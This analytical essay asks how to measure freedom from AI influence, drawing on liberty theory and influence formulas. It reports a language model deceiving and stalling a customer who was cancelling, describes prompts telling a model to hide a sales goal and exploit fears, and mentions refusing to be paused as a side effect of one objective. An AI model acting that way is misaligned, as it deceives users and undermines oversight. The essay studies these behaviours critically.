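# Measuring Freedom from Influence and Manipulation in AI Systems

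## What would a measure of freedom from influence measure?

A person is free from influence when other agents do not steer their choices. Philosophers disagree about whether this is the whole of freedom, a part of it, or a separate good. One definition says that a person is free when no other agent exercises power over them, where exercising power means changing what someone else voluntarily does. For AI, this definition suggests counting the actions by which a system changes what its users choose ("influence actions") and treating a high count as a sign of manipulation or lost autonomy. Whether this count is a good measure depends on what influence takes away from a person, which is hard to specify even in a small commercial case.

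### The subscription case

A woman opens a streaming service's chat window to cancel her monthly subscription. The assistant, a language model the company deployed to persuade customers to stay, asks why she is leaving, mentions that a series she follows returns in nine days, and offers her two months at half price. She thinks it over for a minute and stays. Nobody lied to her, and the cancel button worked the whole time, but she came to cancel and didn't, as the company intended. Has she lost anything?

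Companies already sell assistants for this job. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, reports that an entertainment brand uses one to handle calls from people who want to cancel, and that "save rates are up". This is a vendor's claim about its own product.

A test conversation in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) is a harsher example. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, acted as the service agent under instructions. The customer had a month-to-month plan and was entitled to cancel online immediately, but worried about repaying a $24 promotional discount. The model correctly replied that no repayment was due, then invented a compulsory account review and asked the customer to keep the plan for one more billing cycle. When the customer cited the policy that allowed instant cancellation, the model kept stalling.

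Both customers stayed subscribed, so the two conversations would look the same in a log that recorded only outcomes. Most people would say the company wronged the second customer, but would hesitate to say so about the first.

### Open doors

The usual starting point is the distinction between negative and positive freedom in Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1959). Negative freedom is the area within which a person can act without obstruction by other people. Positive freedom is being one's own master, so that one's decisions come from one's own reasons and purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) illustrates the contrast with a driver who turns left and then right through an empty town. No roadblock stops her, so she is free in the negative sense. She is not free in the positive sense, because she is driving to the tobacconist out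 of an addiction she would like to be rid of, and the detour will make her miss a train she cares about.

Berlin later compared negative freedom to doors, saying that how free a person is depends on which doors are open to her, how many, where they lead and how far open they are. Philip Pettit (2009), in *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, extended the image to cover how one person can affect another's choice by locking a door, jamming it or hiding it.

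The image sorts the subscription cases fairly well. A company that removed the cancel function would lock the door, and one that charged a leaving fee would jam it. The invented account review hid the door, because the customer could have cancelled at any moment but was told otherwise. The half-price offer left the door open and, if anything, added another, because staying at half price was not available before. So on a negative reading, the first woman has lost no freedom. Theorists such as Hillel Steiner would go further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Steiner counts a person as unfree to do something only if it is physically impossible for her. On that view, even the customer who was told about the fictitious review remained free to cancel.

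The first woman may have lost something even though by the end she wanted to stay. Thomas Hobbes would have said she lost nothing, since he held in his dispute with John Bramhall that a locked tennis court is no impediment to a man who has no wish to play. Berlin thought this had to be wrong, because it would let a prisoner free himself by giving up the desire to leave.

Pettit puts the disagreement into a formula that fits the subscription well. On his rendering of Hobbes, a person is more likely to be free the smaller this sum is:

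P(stay) × P(interference if she stays) + P(cancel) × P(interference if she cancels)

Suppose the company never interferes with customers who stay but stalls nine in ten of those who try to cancel. If she is as likely to try to cancel as not, the sum is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Now suppose that pleasant messages about upcoming shows reduce her chance of trying to cancel to one in ten. The sum drops to 0.09. By this measure her prospects of freedom have improved a good deal, even though the company treats customers who try to cancel as badly as before. Berlin's test requires both probabilities of interference to be low, so the 0.9 still counts against the company however content she becomes. A measure that recorded only frustrated wishes would give an assistant credit for making people content with the restrictions it places on them.

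### Whose choice was it?

Counting the options open to people misses the addicted driver's lack of autonomy, and it may miss the same lack in some subscribers. Autonomy means governing one's choices by one's own values and reasoning. In *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) say it requires that a person be competent, that her beliefs and desires be authentically hers, and that her social circumstances support her in acting on them. They think algorithmic systems can undermine all of these conditions without blocking any options, for instance by exploiting fear, addiction, or the ordinary limits of human attention and reasoning.

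We can also vary who receives the half-price offer. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) sets up this kind of comparison. The model acts as a company's chat assistant, and the customer's message discloses either a vulnerability or its absence. In one pair of messages, money is extremely tight or no issue. In another, the customer has nobody to talk the decision through with or has family and friends. The instructions to the model also vary. One version only gives it the objective of getting the customer to choose a particular option. Another adds that the model must hide this objective and that its reply should read like neutral advice. A third promises 100 points for each customer who makes the desired choice and none otherwise, and tells the model to consider what this customer believes, wants and fears before it replies. A lonely customer who receives a message written to those instructions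 may still have every option available, but it is much less clear that the decision is hers.

A measure of freedom from influence can't rely on users' own reports alone. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which treats autonomy as a question of who authored a decision, points out that a user who has gradually handed her judgement over to a system may be entirely satisfied with the arrangement. In that case, her consent is poor evidence of her autonomy.

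Berlin saw a danger in this line of thought. Once we allow that a person's stated wishes may not be her real ones, someone has to say what the real ones are, and that someone may have an interest in the answer. A streaming company could announce that the woman's true self loves the shows and that only a passing worry about money made her want to leave. John Christman, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, tries to escape the problem by ignoring the content of desires and looking at how they arose. If she came to want to stay while she knew the alternatives and weighed them, the wish is her own, whatever anybody thinks of it. If pressure, manipulation or ignorance produced it, it isn't. (What makes an influence manipulative is a dispute of its own.)

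This seems right, but it makes measurement harder. A chat log shows what the assistant wrote and what the customer did, but not whether she weighed anything before acting. Some liberals would rather not check, because they think respecting people means taking their choices at face value.

### Three things to track

In the subscription case, one could measure at least three things: how much others act on the person, which options remain open to her, and whether her choices are her own. Researchers have begun work on all three, mostly separately.

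*Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists measures of the amount of influence, such as acceptance rates (how often users follow a system's suggestions) and shifts in decision thresholds (how far a person's cut-off for deciding moves when the system assists her). *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) builds a metric of human power, which concerns what people remain able to do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) addresses whether people's choices are their own, with a scale that rates the potential of AI use to lead people into actions that do not express their authentic values. At the scale's zero point, a user keeps full control of her decisions while the system helps her clarify goals and explore options.

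That zero point shows how far the quantities can diverge. An assistant that helps someone think may change her mind completely, and would then score high on both influence and ownership. If the company quietly deletes its cancel function, it removes an option without persuading anyone or distorting anyone's values. A person who has let an assistant make every small purchase decision for two years may still have all her options, and no single message may have swayed her much, but she does very little of the deciding herself.

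*Measuring What Matters* also lists questionnaires about perceived control. These measure how free people feel, which is a different quantity. It is worth knowing, but the contented customers in the arithmetic above would presumably report feeling very free.

### Why anyone wants a number

Much of this could be discussed without measuring anything, but one practical reason to measure is to make comparisons. If two assistants both persuade some customers to stay, a regulator or buyer will want to know which does so more, and whether either one pushes harder on people who have said they are anxious or short of money. The experiment with disclosed vulnerabilities also needs a quantity to compare across its conditions.

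Sierra's save rate, which the company reports as an achievement, is close to a measure of influence. A save rate is usually the share of would-be cancellers who end up staying. It doesn't by itself measure the assistant's influence, because some of those people would have changed their minds anyway. Measuring the assistant's contribution requires a baseline, a stated account of what the assistant would have done instead, such as processing the cancellation without comment.

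Another reason to measure influence is that a habit of deference can form over hundreds of conversations without anyone noticing, including the person who forms it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that there is no agreed definition of autonomy in dealings between people and AI, that researchers have limited access to real interaction data, and that few studies follow users over long periods. It also considers whether small losses of autonomy could add up across a whole society, but calls this highly speculative and says that methods for detecting such an effect are lacking. A measure recorded consistently for years would at least give people some data to check the speculation against.

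Developers can also use a measure of freedom in training, where the goal of leaving people free has to be expressed as something an optimiser can raise or lower. This is the riskiest use, because a metric that is harmless for monitoring can be harmful to optimise. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proposes that an AI system should softly maximise an aggregate of the paper's human power metric, and lists strategic manipulation of human beliefs and occasional refusal to be paused among the possible side effects.

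### What the number has to specify

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher Gerald MacCallum argued in 1967 that every claim about freedom has three parts: an agent, the constraints the agent is free from, and what the agent is free to do or become. A measure of influence has to specify all three, along with a period of time, before a result like "this assistant reduces freedom by 12" means anything.

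The measure would most obviously measure the user's freedom, but a figure for one user can differ from an average over a million. An assistant that puts no pressure on nearly all users but a great deal on lonely ones will look mild on average.

A measure must specify whose influence it counts. The assistant wrote the messages, but the company wrote the instructions, and another firm may have trained the model. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* includes a prompt that describes the sales objective as company policy, approved by management and the legal team. A count of only the influence the model exerts on its own initiative will be lower than one that also includes influence the company instructed it to exert. The measure also has to deal with accidents. Berlin held that mere incapacity is not a lack of freedom, so if a storm knocks out the cancellation page, customers are unable to leave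 but not unfree to do so. Theorists disagree about whether customers are unfree if a careless software update knocks out the page. Some ask only whether another person's action caused the obstacle, while others ask whether anybody is morally responsible for it.

Anyone designing a measure of freedom from influence has to decide which choices it covers and how to count the options. Cancelling a streaming plan might count as one option, or as three if it can be done online, by phone or by letter. The total depends on how finely the options are divided, and no fact settles how finely to divide them. The designer also has to decide whether being steered about a streaming plan should count as much as being steered about a mortgage. Weighting choices by importance makes the number more sensible, but it requires a judgement about what matters in life, which a measure of freedom was perhaps supposed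 to avoid.

The result also depends on when the influence is measured. Suppose the customer whom Llama stalled for one more billing cycle cancels at the end of it. A measurement on the first day would show that the model reversed her decision, but one taken two months later would show that it delayed her by a month and cost her a month's fee.

Even if all of this were settled, a count would face two objections. One is that it ignores welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes. An assistant could get the same score for persuading a customer not to cancel a service she depends on as for persuading her to pay for one she never uses.

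The count also leaves out options that someone has made impossible, so long as nobody's behaviour changes. If the company deletes the cancel function for a subscriber who never meant to leave, she keeps paying and the count stays at zero, even though she can no longer cancel.

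## When does another agent's power make a person less free?

Philosophers have described cases in which power leaves people free, and cases in which people are unfree while nobody exercises power over them. Both count against the simple definition that B is free of A if and only if A exercises no power over B. By that definition, the woman who came to cancel was not free of the streaming company during the chat, because it got her to stay. If the definition is right, a count of influence actions measures freedom directly.

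### Power as a difference in probability

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He imagined standing on a street corner and commanding drivers to keep to the right. He would have no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman does have power over drivers when he makes them turn at a junction where most would otherwise go straight.

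He turned this into a formula for the amount of power, M:

M = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act)

One of Dahl's students, Jones, has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it and the chance stays at 1 in 100, M is 0, and asking gives Dahl no power over Jones's holiday reading. If Dahl threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 in 100, M is 0.98. M can also be negative. If a son would have stayed home, but always goes swimming when his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn, M is −1.

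The formula does not include A's intentions, which makes it convenient to apply to software. Dahl himself limited power to relations among people and their groups, offices and governments. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, applies the idea to AI and regards chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users. His rough test is that A can substantially affect B, could have done otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. An assistant that sticks closely to a company's sales script may fail the last condition, in which case the power belongs to the company.

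Dahl was pessimistic about adding such figures up. He could get each of ten students to take an exam on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town. The New Haven police could stop about half the drivers who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought there was no valid way to say whether he or the police had more power, because no single scale combines the kind of behaviour affected, the number of people and the change in probability. Anyone who wants one total for an AI system's influence over subscriptions, diets and votes has the same problem.

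### Persuasion and fences

Carter (2007), in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, starts from a narrower definition by the Italian political scientist Mario Stoppino. For Stoppino, A exercises power over B when A changes what B voluntarily does and the change serves A's interests. "Voluntarily" requires only that B's own will produces the behaviour and that B could have done otherwise. If B walks out of the room because A points a gun at B, A has exercised power. Shoving B through the door would be violence, which Stoppino distinguishes from power because B's will plays no part.

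Stoppino sorted the forms of power by what A works on (B's beliefs, unconscious processes, available alternatives or social surroundings) and by whether A hides what is going on. One of these forms is rational persuasion. The assistant truthfully told the woman that a series she follows would return in nine days, and she stayed because of it, so the company exercised power over her in both Dahl's sense and Stoppino's. Few people would say that this made her less free. Carter takes it for granted that no defender of negative freedom would say so, and a defender of positive freedom has no obvious reason to, since the woman learned something relevant and acted on it.

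So the definition fails in one direction. Felix Oppenheim, another political scientist, avoided this problem by defining social unfreedom in terms of what A does to B's options. On his account, A makes B unfree to do something by making it impossible or punishable, and persuading B does neither. Carter and Matthew Kramer share Steiner's stricter view that only impossibility counts. On that view, Carter is unfree to enter a garden if a neighbour builds a three-metre wall that he cannot climb, but he is free to enter if the wall is two metres high and he could climb it with enormous effort.

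The definition also fails in the other direction, as the deleted cancel function suggested. In Carter's example, the Australian government fences off the whole outback. A man in Milan who never planned to go there has lost a freedom, but the government has not exercised power over him in Stoppino's sense, because the fence keeps him out whatever he wants. Carter uses the term "preclusion" for making an option impossible for someone.

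The table applies Stoppino's main forms of power to the streaming company, with the effect on the woman's options that Carter's analysis implies.

| Form of power | What the company might do | Effect on what she is free to do |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tell her truthfully when a series returns | None |
| Informational manipulation | Invent an account review | None, if she could still cancel by trying |
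| Psychological manipulation | Play on her feelings without her noticing | None |
| Remuneration | Offer two months at half price | Usually an increase |
| Coercion | Threaten her with a $60 leaving fee | Usually a decrease |
| Anticipated reactions | Say nothing, while she expects the fee | Usually a decrease, if she is right to expect it |
| Conditioning | Get her phone company to put pressure on her | Depends on what the phone company does |

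The row on invented reviews matches Steiner's verdict on the customer whom Llama stalled. Under Carter's test, a person is unfree to do something if she would fail because of others even if she tried her best. Someone is unfree to leave a room if it opens only with a 200-digit code that her captor keeps from her. If she wrongly believes that the door is locked, she is still free to leave, because she would succeed if she tried. The stalled customer would also have been unfree to cancel if the assistant had been the only way to cancel and had withheld the steps.

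Carter is consistent about this, but a measure built on his view alone would record nothing wrong in a conversation that most people would call a swindle. He can answer that a swindle is wrong for reasons other than lost freedom, and he may well be right. If so, someone worried about AI manipulation needs another measure besides a measure of freedom to act.

### "Your money or your life"

A bandit says "Your money or your life", and the traveller hands over the money. Hardly anyone would call this a free choice, but it is voluntary under Stoppino's definition, because the traveller could have refused and taken the consequences.

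Carter resolves this by distinguishing freedom to act from acting freely. Freedom to act belongs to a person and depends on which options, or doors in Berlin's metaphor, others have left open. Acting freely describes an action and depends on how and why the person does it. The traveller was free to hand over the money and free to refuse, but he handed it over unfreely because he acted out of fear.

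Theorists disagree about which reasons make an action unfree. Oppenheim's test is whether the person acts from fear of a sanction. Under Serena Olsaretti's broader test, a person acts unfreely if she does something because she has no acceptable alternative. If nobody has threatened him, a worker who takes a dangerous job because the only other choice is destitution acts unfreely by Olsaretti's test but not by Oppenheim's.

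Carter uses a remark by Joseph Goebbels, that anyone is free to write what he likes as long as he isn't afraid of the concentration camp, to show how easily the two ideas are confused. The remark suggests that people lost their freedom by being afraid. On Carter's account, a frightened writer and a fearless one were equally free to write until they were arrested. If they kept silent, they differed in how freely they did so. The regime took away both writers' freedom to combine writing something today with walking down the street unharmed next week.

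Neither test of acting freely catches much of what worries people about chat assistants. The woman who took the half-price offer feared no penalty and had the acceptable alternative of cancelling. The same is true of a lonely customer who stays because of the assistant's calculated warmth. If something went wrong in her case, it concerns manipulation or autonomy, which tests designed for cases involving bandits and desperate workers don't detect. A count of influence actions would include her, along with the traveller and the woman who stayed because of a true fact about a series. But the count doesn't show which of them acted unfreely, because it records that a choice changed but not why.

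### Threats and offers

Steiner argued that threats and offers work in the same way, although most people think that only threats take away freedom. Either can lead a person who prefers doing x to prefer not doing it. A threat makes doing x less attractive, and an offer makes not doing x more attractive. How well either works depends only on how much more attractive not doing x becomes than doing it.

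Carter illustrates the point with a parking space, comparing the threat of a $10 fine for using it with the offer of $10,000 for leaving it empty. Suppose parking there is worth $30 to a driver. Under the threat, she still gains $20 by parking, so she parks. Under the offer, she would give up $10,000 to gain $30, so she doesn't park. On Dahl's formula, the threat has an M of 0 and the offer an M of 1. If influencing people's choices were what made them unfree, the offer would therefore reduce her freedom more than the threat.

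Someone could accept that, but they would then be defining freedom as directing oneself, which is a positive conception. Most defenders of negative freedom instead conclude that neither a threat nor an offer removes the freedom to do the thing in question, so the driver remains free to park in both cases.

Carter thinks the bandit does make his victim less free, even though the traveller can still keep his money and can still walk away. He can't do both, because the bandit would shoot him if he kept the money. The threat removes a combination of options while leaving each single option in place. Carter's quantity, expected preclusion, is built from combinations like this one, each weighted by the probability that others would block it. An offer usually adds a combination. Before the reward, the driver could leave the space empty, but she couldn't leave it empty and then spend $10,000.

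This preserves the common view of threats and offers while accepting Steiner's point that they steer people in the same way. They usually have opposite effects on what people can do. The threatened leaving fee reduces freedom, as the bandit's threat does. The woman can still cancel, but she can't both cancel and spend that $60 on something else. Carter argues that losing money literally reduces freedom, since money gets other people to stop preventing us from doing things. Airline staff, for example, will stop a traveller from boarding without a ticket.

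Bluffs are one exception to the link between threats and lost options, and they matter for AI. A bandit with a toy gun has as much power over a traveller who believes the gun is real as a bandit with a real gun, but he removes no combination of options, because he could not carry out the threat. Carter considers bluffs unimportant in politics because governments want obedience from many people over a long time, and a government that never punishes anyone soon loses it.

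That argument depends on people finding out that a threat is a bluff. Citizens live under the same laws for decades and have time to find out, but a customer may cancel a given service only once. An assistant can tell a hundred thousand customers about a fee the company never charges, and each of them hears the bluff for the first time. This would change many decisions without removing any options, so the count of influence actions would be high while Carter's measure would barely change. An offer the company never means to honour would affect both measures in the same way.

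### The kindly master

Philip Pettit argues that a person can be unfree because of power that someone else holds but never uses. His standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with anything the slave does. A count of the master's influence over the slave would be zero, but Pettit says the slave is still unfree because he can do as he likes only with the master's permission.

Pettit calls this condition domination and the view behind it republican, after the Roman republic. He told the online magazine Persuasion that for the Romans, being unfree meant having a master. The idea also has a long history in England. Pettit (2002), in *Keeping Republican Freedom Simple*, quotes Algernon Sidney, for whom a man who "serves the best and gentlest man in the world" was as much a slave as any other. A dominates B if A has the power to interfere arbitrarily in B's choices. For Pettit,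 A's power is arbitrary if nothing forces A to follow the interests that B avows or would readily avow.

The definition also implies that interference does not always make people unfree. A fair law interferes with people, since it stops them from doing things and punishes some of them, but if the lawmakers have to follow the common interests of those who live under it, they do not dominate anyone. Pettit says that such a law *conditions* freedom, by narrowing the choices people have, without *compromising* it. He therefore considers interference without domination less harmful to freedom than domination without interference. The historian Quentin Skinner, on Pettit's reading, considers them equally harmful.

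Counting influence would reverse Pettit's ranking. A fair, well-enforced law against drunk driving would score very high because it changes what millions of people do every weekend, while the kindly master, who never interferes, would score zero. Anyone who shares even part of Pettit's intuition about the master has reason to doubt that the count measures freedom.

Carter and Kramer share some of the intuition but deny that it calls for a new concept. As *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* summarises their reply, how free a person is now already depends on the present probability that others will interfere with her later. If there is one chance in ten that a master would stop his slave from visiting the next town, the slave is less free today than a neighbour who faces one chance in a thousand, even if neither ever sets out. Even a gentle master has moods, debts and heirs, so the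 probability is never zero. On this view, unused power reduces freedom only to the extent that somebody is likely to use it.

Republican theorists have an answer, which a domestic example illustrates. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) repeats Pettit's example of a woman who heaps praise on a belligerent partner to avoid his temper. If her freedom depended only on how likely he was to interfere, she would make herself freer by grovelling, much as the contented subscribers did under Hobbes's calculation.

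Carter can account for this case. One of her combinations of options is to spend an evening out without flattering her partner, and he is as likely as before to spoil it. Flattering him moved her to a safer combination but did not make the other one any more available. Carter says more generally that correctly anticipating a penalty restricts a person's freedom as much as hearing the threat. So the disagreement is limited to cases where the powerful party would not interfere, whatever the weaker one did, and where that is unlikely to change.

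A view based on overall probability and the republican view can disagree about how free someone is. Suppose a slave's master has a 0.01 chance of turning hostile and, once hostile, would block a given choice with probability 0.9. The overall chance of interference is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. A tenant's landlord has a 0.3 chance of being hostile, but the law would let a hostile landlord get away with blocking the choice only 3 times in 100, so the overall chance is also 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.009. Considering this choice alone, the view based on overall probability has to call the slave and the tenant equally free. Pettit would say that the tenant is much better off, because her protection doesn't depend on how the landlord happens to feel. *Preserving Republican Freedom*, a defence of the republican view, holds that protections should make non-interference as probable as possible in each scenario where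 the other party has the power to interfere.

The arithmetic supports Carter and Kramer if we want a single number and have good estimates of how people will behave. In practice, the estimate of 0.01 is the weak point because it depends on a judgement of somebody's character, while the figure of 3 in 100 depends on laws and courts, which outsiders can inspect. So even someone who thinks freedom is ultimately a matter of probability has a reason to look first at what restrains the powerful.

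Carter also argues that republicans define freedom in a way that undermines their reason for limiting power. This objection applies more strongly to the definition of freedom as the absence of exercised power. Liberals and republicans want to limit power because it makes people less free. If "free" simply means "not subject to power", this amounts to saying that we should limit power because it is power. Carter wants to define freedom independently and then find out empirically which kinds of power reduce it. Similarly, a regulator who defined freedom as a low count of influence actions could not cite lost freedom as the reason for reducing that count.

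### A developer that could steer people but doesn't

Suppose that 200,000 people a month ask the streaming company's assistant to cancel. The engineers have tested instructions that would make 10% of these people stay when they would otherwise have left, but the company decides not to use them. The count of decisions changed by the instructions is zero for as long as the company holds back, although 20,000 decisions a month depend on a setting that an executive could change in an afternoon. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, describes this kind of situation by citing Francis Fukuyama and colleagues, who compared the power of the big technology companies to a loaded gun lying on a table.

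Carter and Kramer's reply does not fit this case neatly, because they weigh the probability that somebody will *prevent* a person from acting, and the unused instructions would only persuade. On Carter's account, advertising affects people's inclinations but not their freedom, so customers would be as free to act as before if the company switched the instructions on tomorrow. He would count the company's ability to lock accounts or remove the cancel function, weighted by how likely it was to do so, but not its ability to persuade customers.

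One could apply the same method to influence. If there is a 5 per cent chance in any month that the company switches the instructions on, the expected number of changed decisions is 0.05 × 20,000 = 1,000 a month. This estimate is better than zero, but somebody has to estimate the probability, and the company's own staff may not know it. A republican would ask what constrains the executive: whether customers would find out, whether anyone could overrule her, and whether she would be punished.

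Hamilton asks these questions about advertising and social media algorithms and concludes that they dominate users, whether or not anybody intends or carries out interference. One of his examples is a man who wants to buy an engagement ring in secret. He shops in a private browser window because otherwise advertisements for rings would appear on his other devices and spoil the surprise. The advertising system has shown him nothing, so a count of its actions towards him would be zero, but he has changed his behaviour because of what it would do. This is an anticipated reaction in Stoppino's sense.

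The example is minor, but the pattern could be common. People who know that an assistant remembers their conversations, or passes them on to advertisers, may stop asking it certain things. Detecting this requires comparing how they behave with how they would behave if the system did not exist, which is much harder than measuring the effect of a particular message.

Hamilton stretches the republican idea in one respect. He quotes Pettit's requirement that there be no doorkeeper who could close, jam or conceal a door with little difficulty or penalty. An algorithm that buries a search result arguably conceals a door, as the invented account review did. An assistant that gives honest reasons for staying does none of these things. The ability to influence people is domination only if it includes the ability to influence them in ways that amount to interference, so the republican case against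 AI needs an account of which influence is objectionable, just as the count does. Most chat assistants could probably deceive as well as inform, so they would easily meet this condition, but someone still has to argue that they do.

Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose paper Hamilton discusses, make a republican argument that government by algorithm could reduce domination. An algorithm has no will of its own, it removes the discretion of individual officials, and its decisions aren't affected by hunger or irritability late in the day. This could be a real gain for someone used to begging a clerk for a favourable decision. But if a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, they argue, citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials, so that customers can challenge the decisions. Otherwise the software may only carry out the will of the people who made it. Hamilton accepts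 this condition and thinks that present platforms fail it, because users can hardly hold them to account, the firms operate across borders, and they change their products faster than states can regulate them.

Maas looks beyond social media to AI systems in core public sectors such as healthcare. She argues that the people who build and deploy these systems dominate those who use them or live with their results, and she attributes this to three causes in combination. Developers make the decisions that shape the system. Technical limits, such as the opacity of many models, make it hard to hold anyone responsible for the results. Economic and institutional conditions strengthen developers while weakening everyone else's ability to object. Her remedy, "design for non-domination", therefore covers legal and economic arrangements as well as software. She doubts that making systems more explainable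 or inviting users to take part voluntarily in their design would be enough. A patient who understands exactly why a model put her low on a waiting list is still subject to someone else's uncontrolled power if she can do nothing about it.

An auditor who took the republican view would examine who can change an assistant's instructions, who would notice, and what users could do about it. Two companies whose assistants behave identically could get different results, so chat logs would be of little use for measuring freedom. This isn't a defect in the republican view, which was never about behaviour alone.

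### Small effects on many people

A person-by-person measure can also miss an agent's power over a group, even when a company uses its power every day. Lazar says that power is more worrying the greater its effect on someone (its degree), the more of that person's life it reaches (its scope), and the more people fall under the same agent (its concentration). He points out that an agent may have almost no power over any individual but a great deal over the group. He gives the example of someone who can shift each voter in an evenly divided electorate by a fraction of a per cent.

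Suppose ten million voters are split evenly between two candidates, and a widely used assistant raises each voter's probability of choosing one of them by 0.3 percentage points. Dahl's M is 0.003 for each voter. No voter would notice, and none would have much of a personal complaint, since the assistant almost certainly did not change her vote. Across the electorate, the assistant moves about 30,000 votes and produces a winning margin of around 60,000. The voters have a complaint as a group, and it is more about how their society distributes power than about what happened in any one conversation. Asking each user for consent would not resolve that complaint, because a person who refuses to use the assistant still lives under the government that the other voters elected.

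This effect would show up in a total across all users but not in an average. However, a total doesn't measure how concentrated the influence is. Suppose two rival companies each reach half of the same voters and push them by 0.3 points in opposite directions. Together they change about 30,000 votes, as many as the single assistant did, but their effects cancel out on average, whereas the single company is in a position to pick the winner.

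## How can an AI system's influence actions be counted?

Dahl's formula measures how much one act changes the probability of one response. A conversation with an assistant contains many acts, so counting influence actions requires applying the formula to each turn, with a rule for which changes are large enough to count. Nobody appears to have published a standard rule for AI systems. The formula below is reconstructed from the definition of exercised power.

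### One comparison per turn

Suppose the choice in question is whether the woman who came to cancel still has her subscription at the end of the day. At each turn the assistant takes some action, a, when it could have taken a baseline action, b, such as listing the steps for cancelling and adding nothing. We compare the probabilities of her possible choices after a with their probabilities after b, given everything said so far. The distance between them is

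d = ½ × Σ |P(x after a) − P(x after b)|

where the sum runs over every choice x open to her. Statisticians call d the total variation distance. Suppose that after the baseline she has a 0.6 chance of cancelling, a 0.1 chance of pausing the plan and a 0.3 chance of staying, and that a message recommending a pause changes these to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The differences are 0.3, 0.3 and 0, so d is 0.3. The formula halves the sum because any probability that one choice gains, another loses. With only two choices, d is the size of Dahl's M, ignoring its sign.

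The count, N, is the number of turns at which d exceeds a threshold, ε. The summed variant, S, drops the threshold and adds up the distances over all T turns:

N = number of turns with d > ε

S = d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T

Her final choice also depends on what the assistant does later in the conversation, so the rule must specify those later actions too. It is convenient to assume that the assistant takes the baseline action at every later turn. We can then imagine replacing the baseline messages with the assistant's real ones, one at a time, until the whole conversation is real. Each replacement changes the probability, and the sizes of these changes add up to at least the difference between the first and last probabilities. Averaged over many conversations, S is therefore at least as large as the effect of the whole conversation.

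However, the convention can credit the wrong message. An assistant might ask the woman what worries her most about money, then use her answer to frighten her. The question would have changed nothing if a neutral reply had followed it, so its d is zero. The second message gets all the credit, and the two-step manipulation counts as one influence action.

### What others have proposed

The closest published formula comes from *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), in which artificial agents learn to play simple games together. At each step, an agent calculates how much the probabilities of each other agent's next action would have differed if the first agent had acted otherwise, then adds up the results. The formula has no threshold, so it resembles S more than N. It was also used for the opposite purpose,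 to reward agents for having more influence. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the agents received this reward whether or not their influence benefited anyone.

*Is AI hijacking your intent?*, an independent researcher's post on Hacker News, proposes a distance called "State Discrepancy" for how much an AI system changes what a user intends. As the distance rises, it crosses thresholds that trigger first a slower update rate, then a warning, then an intervention. This works more as an alarm than as a count, and it is an untested sketch. Posts on discussion forums have suggested listing the "unfreedoms" that AI systems impose on people, without specifying how to tell one unfreedom from two. The blog essay *Is democracy the optimal algorithm for collective freedom?* begins by counting the actions currently available to a person, which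 measures options rather than influence actions.

Other recent measures take a different form. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) scores each of its 120 participants with a weighted sum of their compliance, lack of trust and emotional reactivity. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, find no widely accepted metrics for tracking how people lose the capacity to decide things. They propose to measure which groups can settle an outcome, how small such a group can be and how many of its members are human. These measures could help with the voting example, but they would not show how hard a chat assistant pushed one subscriber.

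### Six truths and a lie

Suppose two streaming companies each have a customer with a 0.1 probability of staying. Assistant A sends its customer six true messages, such as that her series returns in nine days and that she can pause the plan. Each message raises the probability by 0.1, bringing it to 0.7. Assistant B sends its customer one message, which falsely claims that people who cancel can never rejoin. This raises the probability by 0.8, to 0.9.

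With a threshold of 0.05, A has a count of 6 and a sum of 0.6, while B has a count of 1 and a sum of 0.8. A is therefore the more influential assistant by count, but B is more influential by sum.

The count measures how often an assistant influenced the customer, which matters to someone who dislikes being influenced repeatedly. The sum measures how much it influenced her in total. Neither formula depends on whether a message is true. Most people would say that B behaved worse, and B happens to have the higher sum, but three more true messages of the same size would raise A's sum to 0.9, above B's.

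The ranking by count also depends on the threshold and on how the assistant divides information into messages. If we raise the threshold to 0.15, none of A's messages counts, B's lie still does, and the order reverses. At the original threshold of 0.05, A's count falls from 6 to 1 if it puts its six facts into one long message with the same total effect. A company under pressure to report a low count could therefore have its assistant write longer messages, without making anyone freer.

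The formulas also treat every shift of 0.1 as equal, and other ways of measuring distance don't. Compare a message that moves a wavering customer from 0.5 to 0.6 with one that moves a nearly settled customer from 0.89 to 0.99:

| Measure of the shift | From 0.5 to 0.6 | From 0.89 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.020 | 0.081 |
| Odds ratio | 1.5 | 12.2 |

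The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Jaques and colleagues used, compares probabilities by their ratios. By that measure, the second message had four times the influence of the first. The odds ratio divides the odds of staying after the message by the odds before it, and the gap is even wider by this measure. Jaques and colleagues report that the choice of distance measure made little difference to their results, but they were training agents. When a regulator compares two companies, the choice might determine which one ranks worse.

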